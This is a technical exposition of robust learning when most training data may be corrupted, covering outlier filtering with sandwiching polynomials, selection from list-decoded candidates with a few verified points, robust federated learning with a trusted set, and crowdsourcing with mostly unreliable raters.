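### Filtering the inputs before fitting

The algorithm needs a reference sample of clean, unlabelled inputs to learn how clean inputs are distributed. Obtaining such a sample is a substantial requirement, even without labels. The distribution must also satisfy hypercontractivity, the bound on higher moments used in subspace recovery, for polynomials of every degree instead of only quadratic ones. Gaussian inputs and strings of random bits still qualify.

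1. **Look for a polynomial that exposes outliers.** Among polynomials of degree t whose average size on the reference sample is tiny, the algorithm finds the one with the largest total over the training inputs. If even this total is small, it stops filtering.
2. **Remove the points responsible.** Otherwise, it finds the lowest threshold above which training points are at least R times as common as the reference sample predicts for the clean ones, and removes every point above it. Such a threshold must exist, because if large values were less common than this at every level, the total would be small. The algorithm then returns to step 1.
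3. **Fit a polynomial to the labels.** On the remaining examples, it finds the degree-t polynomial p that minimises the average of |y − p(x)|. It predicts +1 where p is above a cutoff and −1 elsewhere, choosing the cutoff that gives the fewest mistakes.

Each search for a polynomial is a convex problem. The filter uses R = 2Q/ε, which is 100 when Q = 5 and ε = 0.1. With these values, at most about one in every 100 points it removes is clean, so a filter that removes 4,000 points loses at most about 40 of the 1,000 clean ones.

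Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the clean ones follow N(0, 1), and the true classifier f assigns +1 when |x| > 3 and −1 otherwise. The adversary adds 4,000 examples at x = 6, correctly labeled +1, to 1,000 clean ones. Since f makes no mistakes, opt is zero and the learner should do very well. But a learner that fits a constant to all 5,000 labels would choose +1 and be wrong on 99.7% of clean data.

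A filter that uses the polynomial x⁴ removes the points farther than about 2.05 from zero, because that is where training points become 100 times too common. They are all 4,000 outliers and about 40 clean examples. Every remaining label is −1, and a learner that predicts −1 everywhere is wrong on only 0.27% of clean data.

### Why the polynomials must bound the classifier

To prove that the fitting step works, we need some polynomial that agrees closely with the best classifier f on the remaining examples. Most of these may still be outliers, so being close to f on average over clean inputs isn't enough. In the example, the constant −1 is very close to f on clean inputs but wrong on every outlier at 6.

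The algorithm therefore relies on a pair of sandwiching polynomials, which satisfy

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

with a very small average gap p_up − p_down on clean inputs. In the example, p_down = −1 and p_up = −1 + 2(x/3)⁴ satisfy the inequality, and their average gap is 0.074. At x = 6 the gap is 32, so a large group of outliers there makes the average gap far too large and the filter notices.

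The gap is itself a polynomial, so the filter keeps its total small on the remaining examples. Since f always lies between the two polynomials, p_down differs from f by at most the gap at every point, including outliers. This means p_down is close to f on the remaining data, so the fitting step makes at most slightly more mistakes there than f does. Adding the few clean examples that the filter removed gives the bound Q · opt + ε.

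The filter removes outliers only when they are R times too common, so the average gap on the remaining data can be of order R times the gap on clean inputs. To keep this average below ε, the gap on clean inputs must be of order ε²/Q. Higher contamination therefore requires polynomials of higher degree. The degree-4 pair in the example illustrates the idea, but its gap is too large for the theorem at Q = 5 and ε = 0.1.

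Ordinary approximating polynomials are enough when the adversary can replace only a small fraction η of the examples. If p is close to f, then p² is close to 1 on average, and the filter can preserve this property. Each outlier then does about as much damage as one wrong label, and the final error is at most 2η + ε. For η = 0.02, the bound is 4% plus ε. The argument gives no useful bound when outliers outnumber the clean examples.

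### What the guarantee costs to compute

An intersection of s halfspaces assigns +1 only to inputs that satisfy all s conditions, as when a lender requires a high enough income, a low enough debt and a long enough credit history. For Gaussian inputs or random bits, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues learns such classifiers in time

d^Õ(Q²s⁶/ε⁴).

This is polynomial in d when Q, s and ε are fixed. But even for a single halfspace, the exponent is of order 250,000 at Q = 5 and ε = 0.1, so nobody could run the algorithm with this guarantee.

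The table compares running times at ε = 0.1 for three kinds of corruption. The polynomial classifiers label each point with the sign of a polynomial of degree q. A monotone function of d bits never switches from +1 to −1 when a bit changes from −1 to +1.

| Class and clean inputs | Only labels are wrong | A small fraction of examples replaced | Heavy contamination, Q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of s halfspaces, Gaussian | d^O(log s) | d^O(log s) | d^O(s⁶) |
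| Polynomial classifiers of degree q, Gaussian | d^O(q²) | d^O(q²) | d to a power that depends only on q |
| Monotone functions, random bits | 2^Õ(√d) | 2^Õ(√d) | at least 2^Ω(d) |

Klivans and colleagues (2026) found sandwiching polynomials of lower degree for Gaussian inputs. They first make two copies of the region where f is +1, one expanded by a small distance and one shrunk, and use them to build smooth functions that lie just above and just below f. Few inputs fall near the boundary, so the two functions are close on average. They then approximate each function by a polynomial inside a large ball. To each approximation they add another polynomial that is tiny near the origin but dominates outside the ball, so that the resulting polynomials stay above and below f everywhere.

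At constant accuracy, this lowers the degree from order s⁶ to about s³ for intersections of s halfspaces, and from exponential in s to about s⁵ for arbitrary functions of s halfspaces. But the new bounds depend more heavily on accuracy. The paper's theorem on heavy contamination omits Q, but the filtering algorithm requires a gap of order ε²/Q. Substituting that gap gives an exponent of order s³Q⁴/ε⁸ for intersections. At Q = 5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this exponent is smaller than the earlier one only for intersections of more than 63 halfspaces.

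### Monotone functions need exponentially many samples

The last row of the table is a limit that holds for every learner, regardless of computing time. Suppose the inputs are random strings of d bits and the true classifier is constant, either always +1 or always −1. The adversary draws as many new random strings as there are clean ones and gives them the opposite label, so Q = 2. The learner receives random strings, half with each label, and has no way to identify the clean half. Whatever it does, there is at least a 50% chance that its error is 1/2 or more.

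The guarantee nevertheless requires a small error, because some monotone function almost certainly fits the whole sample perfectly. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two strings only if one string has a +1 everywhere the other does. For two random strings, this happens with probability at most 2 · (3/4)^d. With d = 100 and 20,000 strings, the chance that some pair is related is about one in 8,000. If no pair is related, every possible labelling matches some monotone function, so opt is zero and the guarantee requires an error of at most ε = 1/4, which no learner can achieve.

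This is consistent with the earlier counting argument, which concerns mistakes on the sample. A monotone function can match every clean example in the sample and still be wrong on half of all new inputs. The trick works until the sample is large enough to contain many related pairs, which takes on the order of (4/3)^(d/2) strings, or about 1.8 million for d = 100 and 10⁶² for d = 1,000.

Monotone functions have good ordinary approximations of degree about √d, which explains the other two entries in their row. The lower bound therefore shows that ordinary approximation isn't enough for heavy contamination. It is still unknown whether a condition weaker than sandwiching would be enough.

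### Lists of labels are a different problem

List learning in classification has a similar name to list-decodable learning but uses lists differently. In *A Characterization of List Learnability*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2022) study learners that return a list of L labels for each new example and succeed if the correct label is among them. For instance, a medical program might list three possible diagnoses for each patient. The setting extends PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, achieve a small error given enough data.

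In this setting, the training examples come from the same distribution as the new ones, and no adversary corrupts them. In the basic version, some classifier in the class labels all the examples correctly. The learner needs a list because the class may be too rich for the data to determine a single label. For example, suppose there are infinitely many inputs and the class contains every way of labelling them "heads" or "tails". Knowing some labels then gives no information about the others, so no learner can reliably predict the label of a new input, but a list of both labels always contains the correct one.

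Charikar and Pabbaraju determine when a class can be learned with lists of length L. They consider sets of inputs on which the class contains a finite family of labellings such that, for any labelling in the family and any input in the set, at least L other labellings in the family differ from it only at that input. Even someone who knew the labels of all the other inputs would then face at least L + 1 possible labels for the remaining one, more than the list can hold. The class is learnable with lists of length L exactly when the size of such sets is bounded.

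In list-decodable learning, each entry on the list is a complete answer, such as a mean or a regressor, so anyone who identifies the right entry can use it for every future prediction. If a learner instead lists possible labels for each example, the user has to choose from a new list every time.

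## Trusted data: choosing from the list with a few verified points

A few data points known to be genuine are often enough to choose one candidate from the list. The data used to produce the list can't settle the choice, because every candidate may fit it equally well.

In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, the learner receives the usual n points, of which an unknown subset of αn are genuine, plus j verified points guaranteed to come from the same distribution as the genuine points. For example, a laboratory might check 20 records by hand and leave another 100,000 unchecked. The question is how far the unchecked records reduce the number of checks needed. The model still assumes that a fraction α of the unchecked points are genuine, because they would be useless if none were.

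### From a list to one answer, and back

Charikar and colleagues sketch reductions in both directions between list-decodable learning and learning with a few verified points. About log m verified points are enough to choose from a list of m candidates. Conversely, if a learner can solve a task with j verified points, then a learner with no verified points can solve it by outputting a list of about (1/α)^j candidates.

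The first reduction compares the candidates two at a time. It assumes that the verified points are independent of the list, and that there is a test that uses one verified point to pick the better of two candidates with probability at least 3/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over j points picks the worse one with probability at most e^(−j/8). The best candidate takes part in fewer than m comparisons, so it loses any of them with probability at most m · e^(−j/8), which is below 1% once j reaches 8 log(100m).

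The second extends the earlier idea of averaging random groups of points. The learner draws 5/α^j random groups of j untrusted points, solves the task once with each group treated as verified, and lists the answers. Each group contains only inliers with probability about α^j, so the probability that at least one group does is above 99%. With α = 0.1 and j = 3, the list has 5,000 entries. The argument assumes that the inliers in the sample are as representative as verified points would be. It also assumes that the original learner still works when the adversary sees all the inliers before adding outliers, but doesn't know which inliers the learner will draw.

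### Comparing two candidates

Chen and colleagues explain how to select a candidate from the list when the inliers come from N(μ, I) and at least one candidate is within ε of μ.

1. Produce the list from the untrusted data alone.
2. For every two candidates at least 4ε apart, project the verified points onto the line through them and average the positions. The candidate on the same side of the midpoint as this average wins.
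3. Return any candidate that has won all its comparisons.

Let μ* be a candidate within ε of μ. In each of its comparisons the midpoint is at least 2ε from μ*, so along the line it is at least ε from μ. The average of j positions has standard deviation 1/√j and falls on the wrong side with probability at most e^(−jε²/2). With 2 log(m/δ)/ε² verified points, μ* therefore wins every comparison with probability at least 1 − δ. Another candidate may be unbeaten too, but only if it is less than 4ε from μ*, because otherwise the two would have met. The answer is therefore within 5ε of μ. (The printed proof says 8ε, which is looser than necessary.)

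The number of verified points needed doesn't depend on the dimension d, because each comparison uses only positions along a single line. Under bounded covariance, extreme inliers can distort an average, so it is safer to choose the candidate with more verified points on its side of the midpoint. If ε is at least 2σ, each point has at least a 3/4 chance of falling on the correct side by Chebyshev's inequality, and about log m points are enough.

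For averages, the learner can skip the comparisons and return the candidate nearest to the average of the verified points. That candidate would win every comparison, because the average lies on a candidate's side of the midpoint exactly when it is nearer to that candidate.

### Ten candidates in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose the list has ten candidates in 10,000 dimensions. Each has the value 2.83 on its own axis and 0 everywhere else, so every two are 4 apart. The true mean is 1 away from candidate 3, in the direction of candidate 7, which puts it at 2.12 on axis 3 and 0.71 on axis 7. Ten verified points might have these averages on the first ten axes:

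| Axis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Here, one candidate beats another if the average is larger on the first candidate's axis than on the second's. Candidate 3 beats all nine others, and candidate 7 beats every other candidate except 3.

The average of the verified points is a poor estimate of the mean μ, about √(10,000/10) ≈ 32 away from it, because each of the 10,000 coordinates contributes a little noise. But the noise on the other 9,990 axes adds the same amount to the squared distance from every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice.

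With ten verified points, candidate 3 has at most a 0.7% chance of losing a comparison. A list of 100 candidates needs 15 verified points for the same reliability, and a list of a million needs 33.

### What the verified points can't do

Verified points break ties. In the earlier example with identical clusters at 0 and 1,000, a single one shows which cluster is genuine.

Selection can't improve on the best candidate in the list. In the ten-candidate example, the selected candidate is 1 away from μ, and using a million verified points wouldn't reduce that error. With that many, the learner should ignore the list and average the verified points, which gives an error of only 0.1.

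The learner can also choose what to verify. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) does this for labels from crowd workers, most of whom may be adversarial. One check exposes a large group of workers if they agree on a wrong label, and if they give the right label to avoid exposure, their majority vote is correct. *A Data Prism* (2017) applies the semi-verified model to ratings.

### How many points a small error takes

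To get a small error from few verified points, the learner needs a longer list. Chen and colleagues combine selection with their high-accuracy list, whose length L satisfies log L ≈ log²(1/α)/ε², ignoring constants. Selection takes about log L/ε² verified points, so the total is of order

log²(1/α)/ε⁴.

Without the untrusted data, we would need to average about d/ε² verified points. The table compares the two methods for α = 0.1 and d = 10,000, again ignoring constants.

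| Error ε | Verified points with the untrusted data | Verified points alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 53,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.02 | 33 million | 25 million |

The untrusted data help when ε is larger than about log(1/α)/√d, which is 0.023 here. In low dimensions they hardly help at all.

However, selecting from the list can increase the error by a factor of 5, so the list has to be accurate to ε/5. This alone multiplies the number of verified points by 5⁴ = 625. In the first row, the 85 points become about 53,000, more than averaging needs. The high-accuracy list also requires an impractical amount of untrusted data, so for now the result is only a theoretical way to reduce the number of points that need checking.

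The claim of needing fewer verified points is more believable at low accuracy. Under bounded covariance with α = 0.1, the fast algorithms return a list of about ten candidates with an error of order 3σ, and we can choose from it using a few dozen verified points. In 10,000 dimensions, averaging verified points alone takes about 1,000 of them to reach 3σ.

### The best possible rate is unknown

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study a more general problem in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupted. The semi-verified model is the special case where this probability is 0 for a few points and close to 1 for the rest. Their estimator picks a threshold t, discards every point whose corruption probability is above t, and applies a robust estimator to the N(t) points that remain. For Gaussian means its squared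 error is of order

t² + d/N(t).

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that in one dimension, no method does better than using the verified points alone by more than a constant factor. A learner with enough verified points to estimate the mean at all might as well ignore the heavily corrupted data.

In high dimensions this bound is too pessimistic. The threshold discards the whole untrusted sample when applied to semi-verified data and leaves an error that grows with d, even though list decoding followed by selection has an error that doesn't. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out this gap themselves and conclude that the high-dimensional problem needs a new measure of how corrupted a dataset is.

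A later result by Chen and colleagues narrows the range for the number of verified points needed but doesn't settle it. By the second reduction, a learner that reaches error ε with j verified points would also yield a list of about (1/α)^j candidates. In enough dimensions, some samples require a list whose logarithm is of order log²(1/α)/ε², so j must be at least of order log(1/α)/ε². At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the number needed is between 230 and 53,000.

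### When the trusted set is biased, poisoned or leaked

All of this assumes that the verified points come from the target distribution. In practice they may come from whichever records were easiest to check.

A bias in the trusted data affects the choice only through its component along the lines between candidates. In the ten-candidate example, the trusted set could be off by 30 on axis 500 without affecting any comparison. But a shift of slightly more than 1 from candidate 3 towards candidate 7 makes candidate 7 the likely winner, and collecting more points with the same bias makes this wrong choice more certain. In general, a bias of size b adds an error of order b that no amount of trusted data removes.

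A few fake points in the trusted set do less harm if the learner counts votes instead of averaging the points. A single fake at distance 1,000 moves the average of ten points by 100, but it gets only one vote out of ten. If μ is one standard deviation from the midpoint, 84% of genuine points vote correctly, so with enough points the right candidate still wins when up to 40% of the trusted set is fake. If μ is only a tenth of a standard deviation away, the limit is about 7%. Fake points also limit the bound of Chaudhuri and colleagues. If a tenth of the trusted points are corrupted, t is 0.1, and the guaranteed error stays on that order however many points there are.

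The adversary also must not see the verified points before it acts. Suppose it learns the ten verified points in the example and places a cluster of αn outliers around their average, which is 32 away from μ. A list-decoding algorithm has to include a candidate near that cluster, since the cluster might be the genuine data, and that candidate then beats every other one.

### Neural networks with a trusted set

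The closest experiments come from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data. In each round, they send updated models to a server, which combines them. Malicious clients can send anything, so the server uses a trusted dataset to help decide which clients to trust.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) made 60% of the clients malicious. Half of these reversed their updates and half trained on wrong labels. The experiments used 450 clients for handwritten characters (EMNIST) and 1,000 for small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the server received updates from 20 clients per round.

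The server had only 900 examples, and they didn't match the clients' data. For EMNIST, they were characters in a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, they were photographs from another collection that had no frogs, one of the ten classes. A model trained on these examples alone reached about 22% accuracy on each task.

In each round, the server estimated how much each update would improve the model on its 900 examples and discarded the worse half. It combined the remaining updates with a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to them), then briefly trained the result on the same examples. The table gives the accuracy when data differed strongly between clients.

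| Task | No attackers | 60% malicious, no server data | Filtering only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 85% | 5% | 2% | 8% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 12% | 12% | 13% | 45% |

So a small, biased trusted set can make training work when it would otherwise fail completely, although a large gap remains on the photographs. The bias also did damage in the experiments. With a different filter, which rejected updates pointing away from the direction indicated by the server's own data, accuracy on a version of EMNIST with more similar clients fell from 85% to 61% with no attackers at all. Mai and colleagues explain that the model got stuck at a point that fit the server's data, and the filter then rejected the clients' updates. Doubling the weight on the server's data brought accuracy back to 83%, so the failure is hard to predict.

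Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, went further, with 27 malicious clients out of 30, seven kinds of attack at once, and a trusted set of 0.01% of the data, or about seven images for the digit dataset MNIST. Every client has to include these images in its training, and the server checks whether the returned model is as confident on them as an honestly trained one would be. When the clients' data differed strongly, FedGuard reached 93% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97% without attackers. FLTrust, an earlier method that compares the direction of each client's update with the server's own, reached 27% with an equally small trusted set. On traffic signs, however, a simpler filter that keeps the updates with the lowest loss on the trusted images did about as well as FedGuard (both 87%), though it had to be given the number of attackers.

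FedGuard's detector learns from simulated versions of known attacks, and the server sends the trusted images to every client, including malicious ones. An attacker could train honestly on those images and sabotage everything else. Jiang and colleagues don't test this kind of attack.

The theory covers these systems only in part. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument much like candidate selection. Suppose the loss on the trusted data is within δ of the true loss for every possible model. If the server keeps the client model with the lowest trusted loss, that model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest clients' average, whatever the other clients send. The assumption has to cover every possible model because the server reuses its trusted data each round, so later models depend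 on that data. Choosing once from a fixed list requires a much weaker assumption, because the two losses need to be close only for the models on the list.

In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) analyze a method that weights each client's update by how much it reduces the loss on trusted data. They prove that, for smooth convex losses, training converges even if only one client is honest. Their bound on the squared gradient, averaged over all training rounds, includes a term that is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the trusted set. It also includes a term for how much honest clients' data differ from each other, which more trusted data doesn't reduce.

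Neither argument explains how seven images can be enough. Even for a single round with 20 models, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,700 trusted examples to guarantee estimates of every model's error rate to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. Mai and colleagues had 900 examples, drawn from the wrong distribution, and leave a theoretical guarantee to future work. Their results and FedGuard's probably depend on the attacks being crude enough to recognise, which a worst-case theorem can't assume.

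## Ratings from crowds in which most raters are unreliable

A requester who collects ratings from a crowd gets perhaps ten ratings per person from a collection of thousands of items, much less than in federated learning, where each client sends the server a whole model. The raters might be students grading each other's essays, customers reviewing products or workers labelling images. A fraction α of them, the inliers, are reliable. The rest may answer at random, copy each other or plan an attack together. In this section, n is the number of raters, m is the number of items, and each rater rates r randomly chosen items. The requester can also check a few items personally.

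### Why votes and agreement scores fail

Suppose every item is either good or bad, and 20% of the raters are reliable and always right. If the other 80% toss coins, about 60% of the votes on each item are correct, so a majority vote works once there are enough votes. But if the other 80% agree to give the wrong answer, 80% of the votes are wrong, and collecting more votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

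A majority can also be wrong without malice. Zeng and Shen's *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* cites an experiment in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg).

Tests of voting methods don't always include crowds in which most raters are unreliable. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated spammers and colluders to four real datasets, but only up to half of all labels. Even within that range, simple majority voting lost accuracy on two of the datasets as the number of spammers grew.

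Another approach is to trust raters who often agree with others, but this can favour unreliable raters who collude. Suppose the reliable 20% are right 90% of the time, and the other 80% collude by always giving the wrong answer. A reliable rater then agrees with a randomly chosen rater about 24% of the time, and a colluder does so 82% of the time.

More sophisticated methods try to remove the colluders first. According to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), algorithms for this setting treat adversaries as outliers and filter them out. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), for example, uses subspace clustering to find them. But the requester can't tell from the clustering which cluster is honest.

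*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives a simple attack that makes it impossible to identify the reliable raters from the crowd's ratings alone when their fraction, α, is below one half. The adversary shuffles the list of items and creates as many fake raters as there are reliable ones. Each fake rater rates an item the way a reliable rater would rate the item that took its place in the shuffled list. The fake group then has the same noise, level of agreement and mix of high and low ratings as the reliable group. At α = 0.2, the adversary can create four such groups, and only the requester's own ratings can show which of the five groups is reliable.

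### Finding the best items with a few personal checks

Steinhardt and colleagues want to find the best items in a collection of m items, where the requester chooses the fraction β to keep, such as the top tenth. Their algorithm returns βm items whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about ε below that of the true top βm.

The reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the requester, as long as they make independent errors and usually prefer the items that the requester considers much better. For example, if each reliable rating matches the requester's good-or-bad judgement with probability 3/5, the reliable raters give good items an average rating of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4, which is enough. The unreliable raters can collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

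One approach is to group raters with similar tastes. At most 1/α separate groups can each contain αn raters, so the requester could check every large group against a few ratings of their own. The algorithm has to find these groups without comparing raters directly, because two raters rarely rate the same items. If each rates 20 of 10,000 items, only about 4% of pairs have an item in common.

1. **Imagine a complete table.** Each rater has a row with a 1 for each item in that rater's top βm and a 0 for every other item. The reliable raters roughly agree, so their rows are nearly identical.
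2. **Fill in the table.** The algorithm chooses entries between 0 and 1, with each row adding up to at most βm, so that the chosen items have the highest possible observed ratings. It also limits the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This limit is a convex substitute for limiting the rank, the number of independent rows needed to build all the others, and it forces raters to share patterns.
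3. **Rate some random items personally.** The requester does this after all the raters have finished, so the adversary can't adapt to the requester's ratings.
4. **Pick the best rows.** The algorithm scores each row by adding up the requester's ratings of the items it selects, and averages the αn rows with the highest scores. An adversary's row may be among them, but only if it selects items that the requester likes.
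5. **Choose the final set.** The average gives each item a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm uses these numbers as probabilities to draw a set of at most βm items, and draws again if the set does poorly on a second sample of the requester's ratings.

The nuclear norm is small when raters agree. Suppose a matrix has 2,000 rows and 10,000 columns, one per item, and each row contains 1,000 ones. Its nuclear norm is about 1,400 if the rows are identical and about 59,000 if the ones in each row are in random places.

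This limit is the only way the adversary can affect the rows of reliable raters, because every other constraint in step 2 applies to a single row or entry. Fake rows can use up part of the limit. If it left room only for the reliable group, a shuffled copy of that group could displace it, so the limit must be at least 1/α times larger. Steinhardt and colleagues increase it by another factor of 2/ε, though they aren't sure this is necessary. They then replace the limit with a penalty on each unit of nuclear norm and prove that the penalty is small, which means that fake rows can't change the reliable rows much.

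Without the cap on each row's total, a spammer could give high ratings to a random half of the items and have far more influence than an honest rater who likes only a tenth of them.

### How much work this takes

The number of ratings each rater must supply is of order

(m/n) / (βα³ε⁴),

and the requester must rate on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items. If the numbers of raters and items grow together, neither workload grows with the size of the collection.

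The requester's workload stays fixed for the same reason that a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. The requester only estimates the average quality of the items each row selects, and a random sample does this equally well for 10,000 items or 10 million. Making the estimates accurate for all n rows would add a factor of log n, but the proof only needs accurate averages over groups of αn rows, which replaces n in the logarithm with 1/α.

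Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and m = n. Ignoring constants, the requester rates about 200 items, which is practical, but each rater has to rate about 156,000. In the example with less precise raters, who have a 3/5 chance of matching the requester, the guaranteed error is three times as large as when the ratings match the requester's on average, and bringing it back down requires each rater to rate 81 times as many items.

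Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that their bound on the number of ratings per rater is far from optimal. They suggest that on the order of log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²) might be enough, which is about 200 in the example. The number of ratings the requester must give is already close to optimal, since any method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε²) of them when α is at most β.

### When each rater sees only a few items

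Meister and Valiant, in *A Data Prism*, consider the opposite situation, with few ratings per rater but an enormous number of raters. Every item has a true value, good or bad, and a reliable rater gets each one wrong independently with probability at most p, where p is below one half. The requester can recover the values of nearly all the items as long as

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

With r = 10 and p = 0, the threshold is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so just under one rater in a thousand has to be reliable. With p = 0.1, it rises to 1/1.8¹⁰, or about 1/357.

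The threshold comes from counting how often each combination of answers occurs. A group of r items has 2^r possible combinations, with an average share of 1/2^r. A reliable rater gets all r items right with probability at least (1 − p)^r, so the correct combination has a share of at least α(1 − p)^r, whatever the other raters do. Above the threshold, this is more than 1/2^r, so the requester can rule out every combination with a share of 1/2^r or less without ruling out the correct one. At least one combination is always ruled out, because they can't all have above-average shares.

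For example, suppose r = 2, α = 0.3 and p = 0, and items x and y are both good. The reliable 30% all answer "good, good". The others might split so that "good, bad" and "bad, bad" also reach 30%, which leaves 10% for "bad, good". This is below 25%, so the requester rules it out and knows that if y is good, x is good too.

Every pair of items yields two such rules, one starting from each item. So for any item x, one of its two possible values must determine the values of at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call that value of x optimistic and the other pessimistic. Their algorithm for r = 2 repeats the following steps.

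1. It guesses that every remaining item has its pessimistic value.
2. The requester checks a random sample. If all the guesses in it are right, nearly all the other guesses are right too, and the algorithm stops.
3. If a guess is wrong, that item has its optimistic value, which settles at least half of the remaining items. The algorithm records their values and starts again with the rest.

For larger r, the algorithm applies the same idea to groups of items. Among any r − 1 items, some combination of values would determine at least a 1/2^(r−1) fraction of the other items. The algorithm assumes that this combination is false, which gives it a constraint on r − 1 items. It repeats this step until it reaches single items, which the requester then checks. If a check fails, the algorithm works back up through larger groups until it finds a combination that is true.

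### The threshold is sharp, but the price is high

If α = 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the unreliable raters can make the data useless. With r = 2 and p = 0.1, α is about 0.309. For any pair of items, reliable raters who get both right contribute 25% of all answers, and those who make mistakes contribute about 2.8%, 2.8% and 0.3% to the other three combinations. The unreliable raters can bring each of these three up to 25%, which takes exactly the remaining 69.1% of raters. All four combinations are then equally common for every pair, whatever the true values are. The same strategy works for any r, and it is easier when α is smaller.

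Above the threshold, the requester needs enough raters for every group of r items, which takes on the order of m^r raters for m items. With 1,000 items and r = 10, that is 10³⁰ raters. Even pairs would take more than a billion raters, because there are about 500,000 pairs and the requester needs about 2,500 raters per pair to reliably tell a 30% share from a 25% share for all of them.

The number of personal checks doesn't grow with m, but it is of order 4^r/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. At r = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10 million. A slower method needs only about 280 for the same values, ignoring constants. It works because no group of r items can show all 2^r combinations, which limits how many very different sets of answers can satisfy all the constraints. At r = 2, for example, a list of about 24,000 candidates includes one that agrees with the true answers on at least 90% of the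 items, however many items there are. The requester then uses the checked items to choose from this list, as with the lists of means in the last section. The search seems to take time of at least order m^r.

A requester who checks only a few items cannot avoid some errors. If the constraints for r = 2 rule out only "bad, bad" for every pair, any single item could be bad, and the requester would have to check nearly every item to find it.

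Meister and Valiant point out that the unreliable raters may be people with different tastes. A company with a large set of anonymous customer ratings could learn what students like by hiring a few students to rate some randomly chosen products, even though nobody recorded which customers were students. This is the most convincing use of the result, because companies can have millions of customers who each rated two or three products.

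Low-rank methods such as Steinhardt and colleagues' probably can't reach such small values of α. If every rater supplies only r ratings, some table of rank r fits all the ratings exactly, so a rank limit can distinguish at most about r groups. At r = 10, that suggests a limit near 1/10 rather than 1/1,024. Whether one method could work with both few ratings per rater and a number of raters proportional to m is still open. For r = 2, following chains of rules from item to item reduces the number of pairs the algorithm needs from order m² to order m^(3/2).

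### Learning a classifier from the crowd

The two methods above evaluate a fixed set of items, whereas Zeng and Shen use the crowd to train a classifier for new ones. The requester chooses the examples and can ask many workers to label each one. Reliable workers mislabel any given example with probability at most η. The classifier can come from any class of threshold functions that a fast algorithm can learn from correct labels, such as halfspaces, and the examples can follow any distribution.

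The algorithm uses the size of each majority to decide whether to accept its label. A wrong majority can include all the unreliable workers and the reliable ones who made a mistake, which is at most a fraction 1 − (1 − η)α of the crowd. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, this is 80.2%, so a label must be correct if more than 80.2% of the whole crowd agree on it. Since the algorithm has labels from only a sample of workers, it accepts a label only when about 95% of them agree.

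When the majority is smaller, the algorithm asks for a verified answer and removes every worker who disagrees with it. At least about 2.5% of the crowd gave the less popular answer, so the algorithm removes at least that share of the crowd whichever answer is correct, but it removes only about 1% of the reliable workers. In the example, the share of reliable workers rises from 20% to at least 20.3%, and the algorithm starts again with the remaining workers. By the update rule in the proof, this share reaches 70% after at most 40 verified answers, and from then on the algorithm trusts ordinary majority votes.

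An earlier method by Awasthi, Blum, Haghtalab and Mansour (2017) required reliable workers to make no mistakes. Zeng and Shen allow mistakes, but only if a reliable worker's error rate η is below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are reliable. At α = 0.2, a reliable worker must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. With a higher error rate, their algorithm might remove reliable workers faster than unreliable ones.

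The algorithm can also keep the number of labels it buys per example constant as the required accuracy increases. It trains three rough classifiers and combines them by majority vote. The first learns from ordinary examples, the second from a selection on which the first does little better than chance, and the third from examples on which the first two disagree. Rough classifiers can be trained on smaller sets, which need fewer votes per example to be sure that every label is correct.

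Workers may also find it easier to compare two examples than to label one. A medical resident might be able to say which of two patients is sicker, even if deciding who needs intensive care takes a specialist. A second version of the algorithm uses such comparisons to sort the examples, then uses binary search to find the point where the labels switch. For 1,000 sorted examples, this search needs labels for only about ten. The total number of questions doesn't fall, but most of them become comparisons.

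The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the main term. In the last two rows, the classifier is a halfspace in d dimensions, and α is the share of reliable workers for both labels and comparisons.

| Method | What it recovers | Work by the crowd | Answers from the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | top βm items, average quality within ε | (m/n)/(βα³ε⁴) ratings per rater | 1/(βε²) |
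| *A Data Prism* | values of all but εm items | r ratings from each of m^r raters | 4^r/ε |
| Zeng and Shen, labels only | classifier with error ε | d/(εα³) labels | 1/α |
| Zeng and Shen, with comparisons | classifier with error ε | log(d/ε)/α³ labels and d/(εα³) comparisons | 1/α |

### A crowd that mostly used language models

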